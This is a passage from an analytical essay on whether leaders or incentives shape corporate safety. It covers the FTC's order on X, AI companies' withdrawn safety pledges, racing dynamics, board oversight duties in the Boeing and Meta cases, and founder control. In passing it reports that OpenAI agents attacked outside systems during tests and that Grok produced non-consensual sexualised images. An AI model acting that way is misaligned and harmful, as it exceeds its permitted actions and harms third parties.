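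Khan wrote that the departures left nobody responsible for adapting Twitter's data policies to the order. Experienced officers can still leave even when an order requires a company to designate officers. In this case, a few people who knew the rules were still at Twitter in December.

### Rebuilding the programme

The duties under the FTC order remained in force after the people who first carried them out had left. Ernst & Young, the assessor, resigned in early 2023, and the FTC approved FTI Consulting as its replacement. In July 2023 X asked a federal court to release it from the order, but the attempt failed. FTI later reported that X had maintained the required programme from May 2023 to May 2025, and it found no material violations.

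This is some evidence that an order can make a company rebuild its safeguards even when its owner wants the order lifted. The evidence is not conclusive, because it comes from an assessor X hired and from X's own summary of the report. A working programme also does not prove that data are safe. In 2025 the media reported that personal information on 200 million X users was circulating online.

X objects to how the FTC used its powers. By mid-2023 the company had answered more than 200 demands for information and handed over more than 22,000 documents. David Roque of Ernst & Young testified that he felt the FTC was "trying to influence the outcome" of his assessment before it began. In December 2022 FTC staff asked X to identify every journalist it had given access to and explain why. X's lawyers call this an attempt to intimidate the company over its speech. Khan replied that the question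 concerned data protection, that X had understood it that way, and that her staff had accepted a limited answer.

The complaint about the demand for journalists' names is the more troubling one. The FTC needed to know who could see private data, but it is much less clear why it needed to know what the journalists wanted to write about. The power the FTC used to uncover the access episode could also let a regulator pressure a platform for other reasons.

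### X's petition to end the order

On 15 May 2026 X petitioned the FTC to cancel the order, or at least to end it by 31 December 2026. The law allows this if changes in fact or law require it, or if the public interest requires it. X's lawyers argue that the order applies to "a company that no longer exists". They write that Musk replaced the owner, board, senior managers and much of the staff, and that everyone responsible for the old failures has left.

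This is an argument that a company's conduct depends on who runs it. If particular managers caused the violations, their departure removes the danger, and new leaders should start with a clean record.

The California Business & Consumer Services Agency, which opposes the petition, notes that the FTC blamed the violations on the company rather than on any individual. The FTC faulted the company for lacking basic controls and for misleading users about why it wanted their phone numbers. New managers could repeat both faults if nothing required them to keep the controls in place.

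Other opponents argue that the order binds the company whoever runs it. Three Democratic senators, in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), point to the order's clause on successors and write that Musk "knew what he was buying". He had signed the purchase agreement a month before the 2022 order, but the 2011 order was already in force, and the sale closed in October, after the 2022 order. Budington (2026), in *X’s FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected*, argues that the change of name doesn't release the company either. If a sale and a rebranding could cancel an order, any company could escape one by reorganising.

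X cites a 1995 decision in which the FTC released the publisher of DC Comics from an order after a change of ownership. But the FTC set that order aside because it was 35 years old, according to a civil society coalition's comment published by Check My Ads (2026), and X's order has been in force for four years.

The coalition also argues that the new leadership makes oversight more necessary. Musk's instruction in December 2022 is the coalition's best evidence, and it contradicts X's claim that there has not even been a "near violation". X now has another reason to use people's data, because it trains AI models on their posts. The coalition and the senators both mention the sexualised images that Musk's chatbot Grok produced of people without their consent. These opponents agree with X that it matters who runs the company, but disagree about whether the present leadership is safer than the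 last.

X also says the order duplicates other privacy laws and has cost it nearly $17 million since 2022. The senators calculate that this is about $4.25 million a year over four years, for a company that Musk bought for $44 billion. X's lawyers also cite a California appeal court's ruling that Twitter's privacy policy had told users about the advertising. The state's supreme court has agreed to review that case on a narrower question. The coalition replies that the test under federal law is whether Twitter misled people when it collected their numbers, not whether a clause in a long policy mentioned advertising.

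X has supporters too. MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026) reports that twelve states, led by Iowa, back the petition. So does the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026), which objects to FTC consent orders in general. Villafranco (2026), in *Rethinking FTC Order Duration*, criticises the agency's habit of imposing twenty-year orders. The think tank TechFreedom agrees that the FTC has too much power to push companies into consent orders. But it wants the agency first to write general rules on how long orders last and when they can end, and then to deal with X, partly to avoid charges of favouritism.

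That worry is serious because enforcement also depends on who runs the regulator. Khan's FTC made frequent demands of X. Under her successor, Andrew Ferguson, the White House has told the agency to review orders that burden AI innovation, and the agency has already cancelled one against Rytr, an AI writing service. Law360's *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC* reports that the Supreme Court ended the commissioners' independence from the president in June 2026. A constraint that still bound Twitter after its sale may therefore not survive new leadership in Washington.

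The FTC (2026) took public comments on the petition until 2 July and said the commissioners would then vote. No decision was public by early December 2026. If the order is still in force in January, X will have to start preparing for its next outside assessment.

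## How competition and investors weaken safety commitments

Twitter's conduct changed when its owner did, but companies have also changed course under the same leaders. Google in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 each withdrew a safety promise under the chief executive who had made it, and each cited competition in explaining the decision.

### Amoral drift

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for a company's gradual loss of its social aims under market pressure. They think this can happen even when most shareholders share those aims. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) applies their argument to AI companies.

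Hart and Zingales point out that a company can often avoid a harm more cheaply than anyone can repair it. For example, leaving coal unburnt costs less than cleaning the air afterwards. Governments also can't regulate every harm, so shareholders who care about pollution may want their company to give up some profit. Suppose a founder builds such a "clean" company and sells its shares to the public. A bidder then offers more than the market price, planning to raise profits by running the company "dirty".

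Each shareholder weighs the extra money against the damage, but she counts the damage only as far as she feels responsible for it. In an invented example, a shareholder owns 100 shares worth $100 each and would give up $5,000 to keep the company clean. The bidder offers $110 a share, so she would gain $1,000 by selling. If the decision were hers alone, she would refuse. But among many thousands of shareholders, she may have one chance in 10,000 of deciding the outcome, so she counts the damage as only 50 cents and sells. The others reason the same way, and the company turns dirty even though most of them wanted it clean.

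Directors who foresee a takeover bid and want to keep control can adopt the dirty strategy before any bidder appears. Many also believe that the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value, so they may adopt it even when no bid is likely. In fact, the business judgment rule gives them much more discretion than that.

A founder who wants to protect a company's social aim from investors can write it into the charter, keep control through dual-class shares, or give the board the independence of a charitable foundation's board. All these remedies take power from shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted versions of them, but the Harvard chapter argues that the companies should have guarded against people other than shareholders.

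### Staff and suppliers who own shares

A young AI company has few ordinary shareholders to pressure it, but it depends on researchers who could find another job within days and on the large technology companies that supply its computing power. It can't afford to pay them all in cash, so it pays partly in shares. The chapter calls these people and companies "superstakeholders" because they want profit as much as any investor does and can also cripple the company by leaving.

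Staff and Microsoft, rather than ordinary shareholders, forced OpenAI's board to take Sam Altman back in 2023. Employees who own shares gain from risky growth, so they have less reason to prefer a stable employer than people on a fixed salary do. In February 2024 OpenAI's staff could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Microsoft was both an investor in OpenAI and its main supplier of computing, and Altman once told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would paralyse the company's work.

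The chapter presents its account of motives in that episode as speculation, since employees may simply have thought the dismissal unfair. Staff can also push for caution. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Staff who are hard to replace have power whatever their aims, and owning shares gives them one strong reason to favour growth.

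Companies could tie share awards to safety, but someone would have to measure it. Such awards also usually pay out after three years, and some hazards may take longer to appear. A company could also borrow at low interest by agreeing that the loans will turn into shares if it abandons its mission, but few investors with enough money are likely to accept those terms.

Large computing contracts add to the pressure, because a company that signs them needs its revenue to keep growing. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Anthropic also listed its shares in November 2026, so it now has the scattered shareholders described in the original theory. A bidder would still have to deal with the trust that elects most of its directors.

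### Google's pledge on weapons

In June 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a list of AI applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Thousands of Google employees had just protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Pressure from staff, who were in short supply, had pushed Google towards restraint, and it had decided not to renew the contract.

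On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of forbidden applications from its AI principles. In the new principles, it promises human oversight and due diligence in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Sundar Pichai was still chief executive. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, announced the change with James Manyika, another senior executive. In July 2018 Hassabis had signed a public pledge not to support the development of lethal autonomous weapons.

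Hassabis and Manyika wrote of a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it, with companies and governments working together in areas including national security. Human Rights Watch responded that Google's reversal showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, told Bloomberg that Google would now probably work on technology that can kill people.

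Now that Google has deleted the pledge, an employee who objects to a military project can no longer point to a published promise and has to argue about what international law allows. The deletion doesn't prove that Google has built a weapon. A defender could also say that democratic armies will buy AI from somebody, and that a supplier with human rights rules is better than one without any.

The case is at best suggestive evidence about whether leaders or circumstances determine how a company behaves. A new administration had taken office in Washington two weeks earlier, and staff protests may have worried Google less than they did in 2018. Leaders who stay can also change their minds, and Hassabis may have sincerely come to think that refusing military work was a mistake.

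### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has explained its reversal in more detail. In September 2023 it became the first AI company to publish a safety framework, a set of rules for testing models and for what must happen before release. The framework, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards in place before going further if a model reached a certain capability, such as helping people make biological weapons.

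Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, quote the policy's older wording, in which Anthropic called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until its safeguards held the risk to an acceptable level. Readers took this to mean that the company would stop if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February 2026 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strongest measures, including security good enough to stop most governments from stealing a model, are now in the second group. The company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Dario Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, was chief executive under both the earlier version and this one.

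The February policy still promised delay in two situations. If Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon match its highly capable model, it would delay until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If all the relevant competitors had strong safety measures, Anthropic would wait until its own were at least as good. Neither promise covered a close race against a less careful competitor, when a promise to stop would matter most.

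Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its test results were ambiguous. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either, and newer models had arrived by the time slow laboratory studies were finished. The US government had shown little interest in safety rules. Some of the security that the old policy pointed towards was also impossible for one company, because the research organisation RAND had judged the highest security level "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have betrayed the policy's purpose.

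Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before competition had forced it to choose whether to keep it.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research institute GovAI, disliked the change at first. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They also thought an actual pause would have been a convincing warning to governments. They feared that other companies, many of which had modelled their own frameworks on Anthropic's, would use the change as an excuse. And they argue that if no company can act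 alone, Anthropic should have been pressing harder for regulation.

But the old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote in the second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protections. The policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive duties. Williams and Freund, who had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also valued its new duty to publish regular risk reports, though these rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

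In February, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but changed its promise about future conduct. The episode is therefore evidence of drift in commitments, but not yet in safety conduct.

### Why neither company slows down alone

Extending the earlier calculation about early release puts the reasoning in the February policy into numbers, which are again invented. Companies A and B each choose whether to race or to wait until a model is safer. A's total is its commercial gain minus w times the harm to other people, where w is the weight A's leader puts on that harm. B faces the same figures with the roles reversed.

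| A | B | A's gain | Harm to others | A's total if w = 0 | A's total if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| waits | waits | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| races | waits | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| waits | races | 0 | 100 | 0 | −50 |
| races | races | 50 | 140 | 50 | −20 |

If neither leader cares about the harm, A does better by racing whether B waits (100 rather than 60) or races (50 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 50, although they would both have got 60 by waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to wait won't last unless something enforces it, because each company gains by breaking it.

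With w at 0.5, each company does best if both wait, so A will wait if it trusts B to do the same. If A expects B to race, it will race too, because racing would give it −20 and waiting −50. More caring leaders make an agreement much easier to keep, but they don't make either company willing to slow down alone. A's restraint would only cut the harm from 140 to 100, so A would wait while B raced only if w exceeded 1.25, which means caring more about harm to strangers than about the company's own gain.

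That last result depends on B racing regardless of what A does. If A's pause led B to slow down too, the third row would no longer describe what happens when A waits, and waiting would be much more attractive. Anthropic's critics and defenders disagree largely about whether other companies would slow down if a front-runner paused.

### The calls to slow down in September 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) argues that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models. Amodei wrote that AI had been speeding up the development of its successors since about the summer, and he was alarmed that OpenAI agents had attacked outside systems during tests. He proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first, access for outside evaluators. The second, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, needs agreement among companies in democratic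 countries, and he noted that some forms of it are legally difficult without government support. The third needs agreement with authoritarian governments.

According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Altman agreed and promised the same first step, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis endorsed the direction but said the details still needed work. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that all this took nine hours. None offered to slow down regardless of what the others did. The employees had given the reason in their July statement, writing that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

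These statements fit both the last column of the table and the one beside it. A leader with w = 0 also wants everyone else to wait, and would gladly call for a general slowdown while planning to cheat, so such a call is weak evidence of anyone's values. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public while speaking of a $30 trillion market. He was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine, but he objected to letting the industry police itself when there is more money in moving fast.

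In a second essay on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company shows that responsible practices are possible and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take an interest in it. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees this as the problem, because Anthropic draws others into the race to advance AI as well as the race to the top. He considers even Anthropic's own safety standards badly inadequate.

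### A delay of six weeks

The same essay announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing the models to projects such as alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

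Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged it very differently by estimating how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median delay of 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The delay is so short because only the training run stops, while research continues. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to study the waiting period, including the longer version that Amodei wants written into law.

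| Measure | What it delays | Median or estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks late | dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |

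All five figures come from versions of one forecasting model, so they aren't independent estimates, and those for the waiting periods assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. They still give a rough sense of scale, and all fall far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei, in his September essay, hoped slowing down might gain. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 when driving near a cliff in thick fog.

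Some readers doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one suggested that Anthropic might just have finished a round of pretraining and be using its computers for the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that the company was also moving researchers to safety work, which is a sacrifice. A third thought an employee would expose a fake pause after such a public promise.

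Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on news of the delay. The week before, they had fallen below their initial price of $83. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but the theory of amoral drift would not lead us to expect this rise unless shareholders thought the delay would cost them almost nothing.

Anthropic's training delay is some evidence that leaders' values matter. The company's competitors had the same warnings and similar incentives, and in February Anthropic had given up the promise that would most clearly have required it to wait. The company may also have had less noble motives. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that power in Washington was about to shift and that demands for new restrictions were growing, so showing restraint was politically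 useful.

The size and timing of the delay show how little those values can do alone. Anthropic delayed the run while it was ahead, for less than the few months that usually separate it from its competitors, and continued its research. This is close to the first situation in which Anthropic still promised to wait under its February policy. Amodei says he will postpone the run further if necessary. Doing so after a competitor had overtaken Anthropic would be much stronger evidence that his values can outweigh competition.

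## What boards must do about safety, and when founders can overrule them

No law required Anthropic to delay its training run, and under the business judgment rule a court would almost certainly have let its directors choose a faster schedule. But directors of Delaware companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Boeing, have one duty that bears directly on safety. They must set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board and heed its warnings, and shareholders can sue them if they don't.

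### What shareholders have to prove

Lawyers call this oversight duty the Caremark duty, after a health care company that paid about $250 million because its staff had paid doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent it. In 1996 the Delaware judge William Allen approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure information about legal compliance reaches them, and he warned that such claims would be among the hardest to win.

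According to Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas (2021), in *Boeing*, shareholders have to show either that the board had no system at all for reporting the company's most critical risks, or that it had one and consciously ignored the warnings. In both cases they must show that the directors acted in bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. Most company charters exempt directors from damages for carelessness, so a shareholder who can prove only carelessness, even gross carelessness, usually gets nothing.

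Shareholders must also normally ask the directors to bring an oversight claim, because the claim belongs to the company. They can skip this step if too many directors could not judge the request impartially, for instance because they would probably be liable themselves. Most oversight cases end at this stage, before any witness testifies.

For more than twenty years judges dismissed almost all of these lawsuits. That changed after listeria in ice cream made by Blue Bell, an American company, killed three people in 2015. The company had to recall everything it sold and came close to bankruptcy. Blue Bell's managers had reported to the board on operations in general, but they could decide for themselves whether to mention food safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), a unanimous Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead. The court said the board's duty of oversight "would be a chimera"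 if such a discretionary arrangement could satisfy it (quoted in JD Supra).

The court called food safety "mission critical". Boards have wide freedom to choose which risks to monitor, and a board that never discusses a minor risk may just have sensible priorities. But a company that sells only ice cream may not survive if its ice cream kills people. If its directors have no regular way to learn whether the ice cream is safe, they have probably not tried to oversee the company at all, which makes it much easier to infer bad faith.

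Weinstein and fellow lawyers describe several similar claims that judges allowed to proceed in 2019 and 2020. All involved extreme facts. In one, a drug company had allegedly pooled leftover medicine from syringes and contaminated it. They say the claims went forward mostly because courts had become more willing to let shareholders inspect a company's internal records before suing.

In January 2023, the Delaware Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to officers in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. Shareholders accused David Fairhurst, the head of human resources at McDonald's, of ignoring sexual harassment across the company and taking part in it. The judge, Travis Laster, rejected Fairhurst's argument that only directors owed the duty, and held that officers owe it within their own areas of responsibility. By the same reasoning, the head of safety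 at an AI company who hid a serious danger from the board could be personally liable.

But on 1 March 2023 Laster dismissed the shareholders' claims against the directors (Goodwin, 2023). The directors could then judge impartially whether McDonald's should sue Fairhurst, and the shareholders had never asked them to sue, so the claim against him failed too.

### What Boeing's directors did not ask

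Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a faulty sensor led the flight control software to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots had not had enough training to recognise and counter the fault. Airlines could not fly the model for about two years.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new aircraft in the United States, had delegated much of that work to Boeing employees. It also relied on Boeing to explain the software. In a January 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled FAA staff about how the software worked. It agreed to pay a $243.6 million criminal penalty and more than $2 billion in compensation. Directors who assumed that the FAA was checking the aircraft independently were relying in part on their own company.

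Shareholders who wanted to sue the board first obtained more than 44,100 internal documents, totaling over 630,000 pages. In September 2021 the judge, Morgan Zurn, allowed their claims against the directors to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so what follows is the shareholders' account. It had strong documentary support, but no court tested it at trial.

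Weinstein and colleagues summarise the allegations. While Boeing was developing the MAX, no director asked about its safety. The board mainly wanted to know how quickly and cheaply the company could produce a rival to a new Airbus model. It let the chief executive settle the design and build the aircraft without further approval. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, although many other aviation companies had such a committee. The audit committee dealt with risk, but mostly financial risk. Engineers could report safety concerns internally, but the procedure had no link to the board, and their concerns never reached it.

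After the first crash, managers took a week to notify the directors and then told them a meeting about it was optional. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, blamed the crew, assured the directors the aircraft was safe and focused on public relations. Nobody kept minutes of the board's first meeting after the crash.

Zurn found it reasonably conceivable that the directors had breached the duty in both possible ways, by setting up no system and by ignoring the warning from the first crash. Where the minutes did not mention safety, she inferred that the directors had not discussed it. After the second crash, one director had urged the others to take safety more seriously and described how another company's board did so. She took his comments as a sign that some directors knew they were falling short.

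The parties settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing. Boeing had already created an Aerospace Safety Committee on its board and separated the jobs of chief executive and chair in 2019, after the second crash. In the settlement, it accepted detailed requirements for reporting to the board and the committee, and promised to have at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety.

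### The door plug

Boeing's board dismissed Muilenburg in December 2019, nine months after the second crash. His successor, David Calhoun, had been on the board since 2009, including while the company developed the MAX. On 5 January 2024, with Calhoun in charge and the reforms in place, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew off a 737 MAX 9 at about 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries, and the aircraft landed safely.

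Investigators found that four bolts were missing. Workers had removed them to repair some rivets and had not put them back. Nobody on the job that day had experience opening and closing door plugs, and the workers closed this one without an inspection or a record of what they had removed. A later FAA audit identified 97 alleged breaches of the agency's rules.

Shareholders sued again, but the board was now very different, and the same judge dismissed their case on 13 August (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*).

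| | Before the crashes | After the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Committee responsible for aircraft safety | none | at least 23 meetings from January 2022 to July 2024 |
| Safety on the board's agenda | not a regular item | discussed at every meeting |
| Safety concerns from staff | no route to the board | regular updates on the reporting programme |
| Response to an accident | managers told the board a week later | committee met within a day |

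The shareholders' complaint contained 95 pages of warnings, taken from reports to the board, about inexperienced staff, defective parts, debris left in aircraft and poor records. Zurn rejected them because many described ordinary business risks rather than breaches of the law, others were unrelated to the missing bolts, and the reports that did describe breaches also described what managers were doing about them.

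The third reason, and the hardest to accept, is that directors may leave a known problem to managers who are working on it. Some Boeing workers had been stamping manufacturing steps as complete when they were not, and the board's committees heard about this repeatedly. In 2023 managers reported that the rate of such errors had been steady since 2021 and that their efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn put the errors in this category, though an engineer might think that three years without progress was a reason for directors to intervene.

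Her main worry was that a stricter rule would punish boards for being well informed. If every report of a problem could later count as a warning that directors had ignored, managers would have a reason to write fewer reports, and the board would end up knowing as little as Boeing's had in 2018. Boeing's lawyers argued that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". That is a good argument against making directors personally liable for every fault they have read about. But without that liability, the duty requires directors to make an honest attempt at oversight and leaves the quality of the attempt almost entirely to them.

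In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and Weiden (2026) read the ruling as a limit on future claims. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) places it in a line of recent decisions that defer to boards' judgement.

It is difficult to say whether Boeing became safer. No later MAX accident has been nearly as severe as the two crashes, but the National Transportation Safety Board concluded in June 2025 that the door plug failure reflected "systemic" problems in production, and the Department of Justice decided that Boeing had broken its 2021 agreement. Kelly Ortberg, an outsider, replaced Calhoun in August 2024. The FAA had limited 737 MAX production to 38 a month since the door plug failure, and in October 2025 it let Boeing raise production to 42. That decision suggests some progress under Ortberg,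 but a few years without a disaster prove little, since fatal accidents are rare even for a careless manufacturer.

### Do safety committees work?

Fan and Nguyen want the law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. They base this on case studies of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, not on data about whether such committees prevent harm.

Boeing is the most closely documented example, and the evidence is mixed. The new committee clearly changed what directors knew and how fast they reacted. After the blowout it met three times in a week, and some of its members were due to join an inspection of the factory. But by then the committee had existed for more than four years, and its reports had covered bad stamping, defective parts from suppliers and repairs done out of sequence. The aircraft still left the factory without its bolts. Nobody knows how many other accidents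 the committee prevented, and Boeing lost many experienced workers during the same period because of the pandemic.

To measure a safety committee's effect properly, a researcher would have to compare companies that gained one for reasons unrelated to their safety record with similar companies that didn't. But companies usually create these committees after a disaster, as Boeing did, when managers, regulators and engineers are also changing their behaviour. A simple comparison could make the committees look more effective than they are, because safety tends to improve after an unusually bad year anyway, or less effective, because the companies that need them most are the most likely to have them.

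### Is AI safety a legal risk or a business risk?

It is unclear how a court would apply the oversight duty to an AI company, though Blue Bell seems a close comparison. If a company sells little except AI models, and a dangerous model could kill people and ruin the company, its directors need a regular way to find out whether the models are safe. OpenAI's board has a committee for this, so a shareholder could hardly claim that the board had no system at all.

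The distinction between legal and business risk would cause more trouble. Directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, but they may decide that a lawful risk is worth taking. Zurn cites an earlier ruling on SolarWinds, a software company whose products Russian hackers had used to break into its customers' networks. The judge knew of no Delaware decision that had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor a business risk. He thought a company's board could decide how much effort to put into stopping other people's crimes, unless a statute or regulation required more.

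Many of the gravest dangers from AI are crimes by other people, such as using a model to attack computer networks. If no law specifies how an AI company must test for these dangers, its directors could read an alarming report, approve the release and probably escape liability. A law requiring specific tests would increase their risk of liability even if the fines were small, because directors who knowingly let the company skip a test would also be breaching their duty to shareholders.

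### Ten votes a share

Everything so far assumes that the board can overrule the chief executive. Boeing has no controlling owner, so its directors were able to dismiss Muilenburg, though they were slow to do it. In many technology companies, the founder holds shares with extra votes and can dismiss the directors.

Under a dual-class structure the public buys shares with one vote each, while the founder keeps shares that usually carry ten. Suppose a company has 100 shares and its founder owns 15 of them. Those 15 shares carry 150 votes and the other 85 carry 85, so the founder has 150 of 235 votes, or about 64%. In general, if s is the founder's fraction of all shares, the founder's fraction of the votes is

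10s / (1 + 9s)

| Founder's part of the shares | Founder's part of the votes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 34% |
| 9.1% | 50% |
| 15% | 64% |
| 25% | 77% |

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs just over one eleventh of the shares to outvote all the other shareholders combined, so he can sell most of his shares and still choose every director.

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta and controls about 60% of the votes, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026). The formula gives almost exactly the same share of votes.

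SpaceX now owns both xAI, Musk's AI company, and X, formerly Twitter. In the filing for its 2026 share sale, SpaceX estimated that Musk would hold about 82% of the votes afterwards. His class of shares also elects a majority of the board. Fortune (2026) reports a letter in which investors objected that only holders of this class can remove Musk as chief executive, as chairman or from the board, and that he would have to vote against himself because he controls their vote. SpaceX has also registered as a "controlled company", which exempts it from the stock exchange's rule that most directors must be independent.

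Nobody can overturn Musk at SpaceX. In early 2024, though, he said he wanted about 25% of the votes at Tesla, his car company, which he called "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned".

An independent director in such a company can still demand information, ask for outside advice, vote no and have her reasons put in the minutes. She owes her duty to the company rather than to the founder, and can tell him that a plan would expose the whole board to a lawsuit. If she resigns from a listed American company over a disagreement, the company has to disclose the dispute, which may alarm investors and regulators. But the founder's votes probably put her on the board, and if she resists for long he can replace her with someone more agreeable. Similarly, a safety committee whose members he can replace at the next election can delay a decision or make it embarrassing only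 while he tolerates it.

### The case against Meta's directors

In 2018 the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook (now Meta) had been under an FTC privacy order since 2012, so this was a matter of legal compliance as well as business risk. In 2019 the company paid the FTC $5 billion to settle.

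Shareholders sued Zuckerberg, Sheryl Sandberg (the company's second-in-command) and other directors and officers. They accused the board of repeatedly failing to stop privacy violations. They also alleged that the company, whose directors Zuckerberg could dismiss, had overpaid the FTC to protect him from personal liability.

The trial began on 16 July 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) calls it the first trial of Caremark claims, almost thirty years after the original ruling. The parties settled after one day of testimony, before Zuckerberg had to take the stand. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026), the shareholders originally sought at least $7 billion. They got $190 million, less than 3% of that, and insurers are paying it.

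As at Boeing, the settlement money goes to the company. Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta, so he indirectly gains from a payment that settles claims against him. Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement* reports that the settlement also requires changes to privacy oversight and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It did not change his voting control. Because the case settled, no judge decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

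The chance and size of a penalty (p and L in the earlier model) have both been small for directors facing oversight claims. Few cases reach trial, and insurers paid in the two largest technology and aviation cases. The threat still has some effect. Directors dislike giving evidence about their failures, a settlement can tighten the rules on what a board must be told, as it did at Boeing, and law firms use these cases to frighten other boards into keeping better records. But a founder determined to release a product has little to fear from such claims.

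### The case for letting founders keep control

The best defence of dual-class shares is that they protect a company from amoral drift. A founder who holds a majority of the votes and wants to spend money on safety can refuse a takeover bid, accept years of lower profits or hold back a product, and impatient fund managers cannot remove him. Anthropic's founders gave themselves a controlling vote on most shareholder matters for similar reasons before their company went public.

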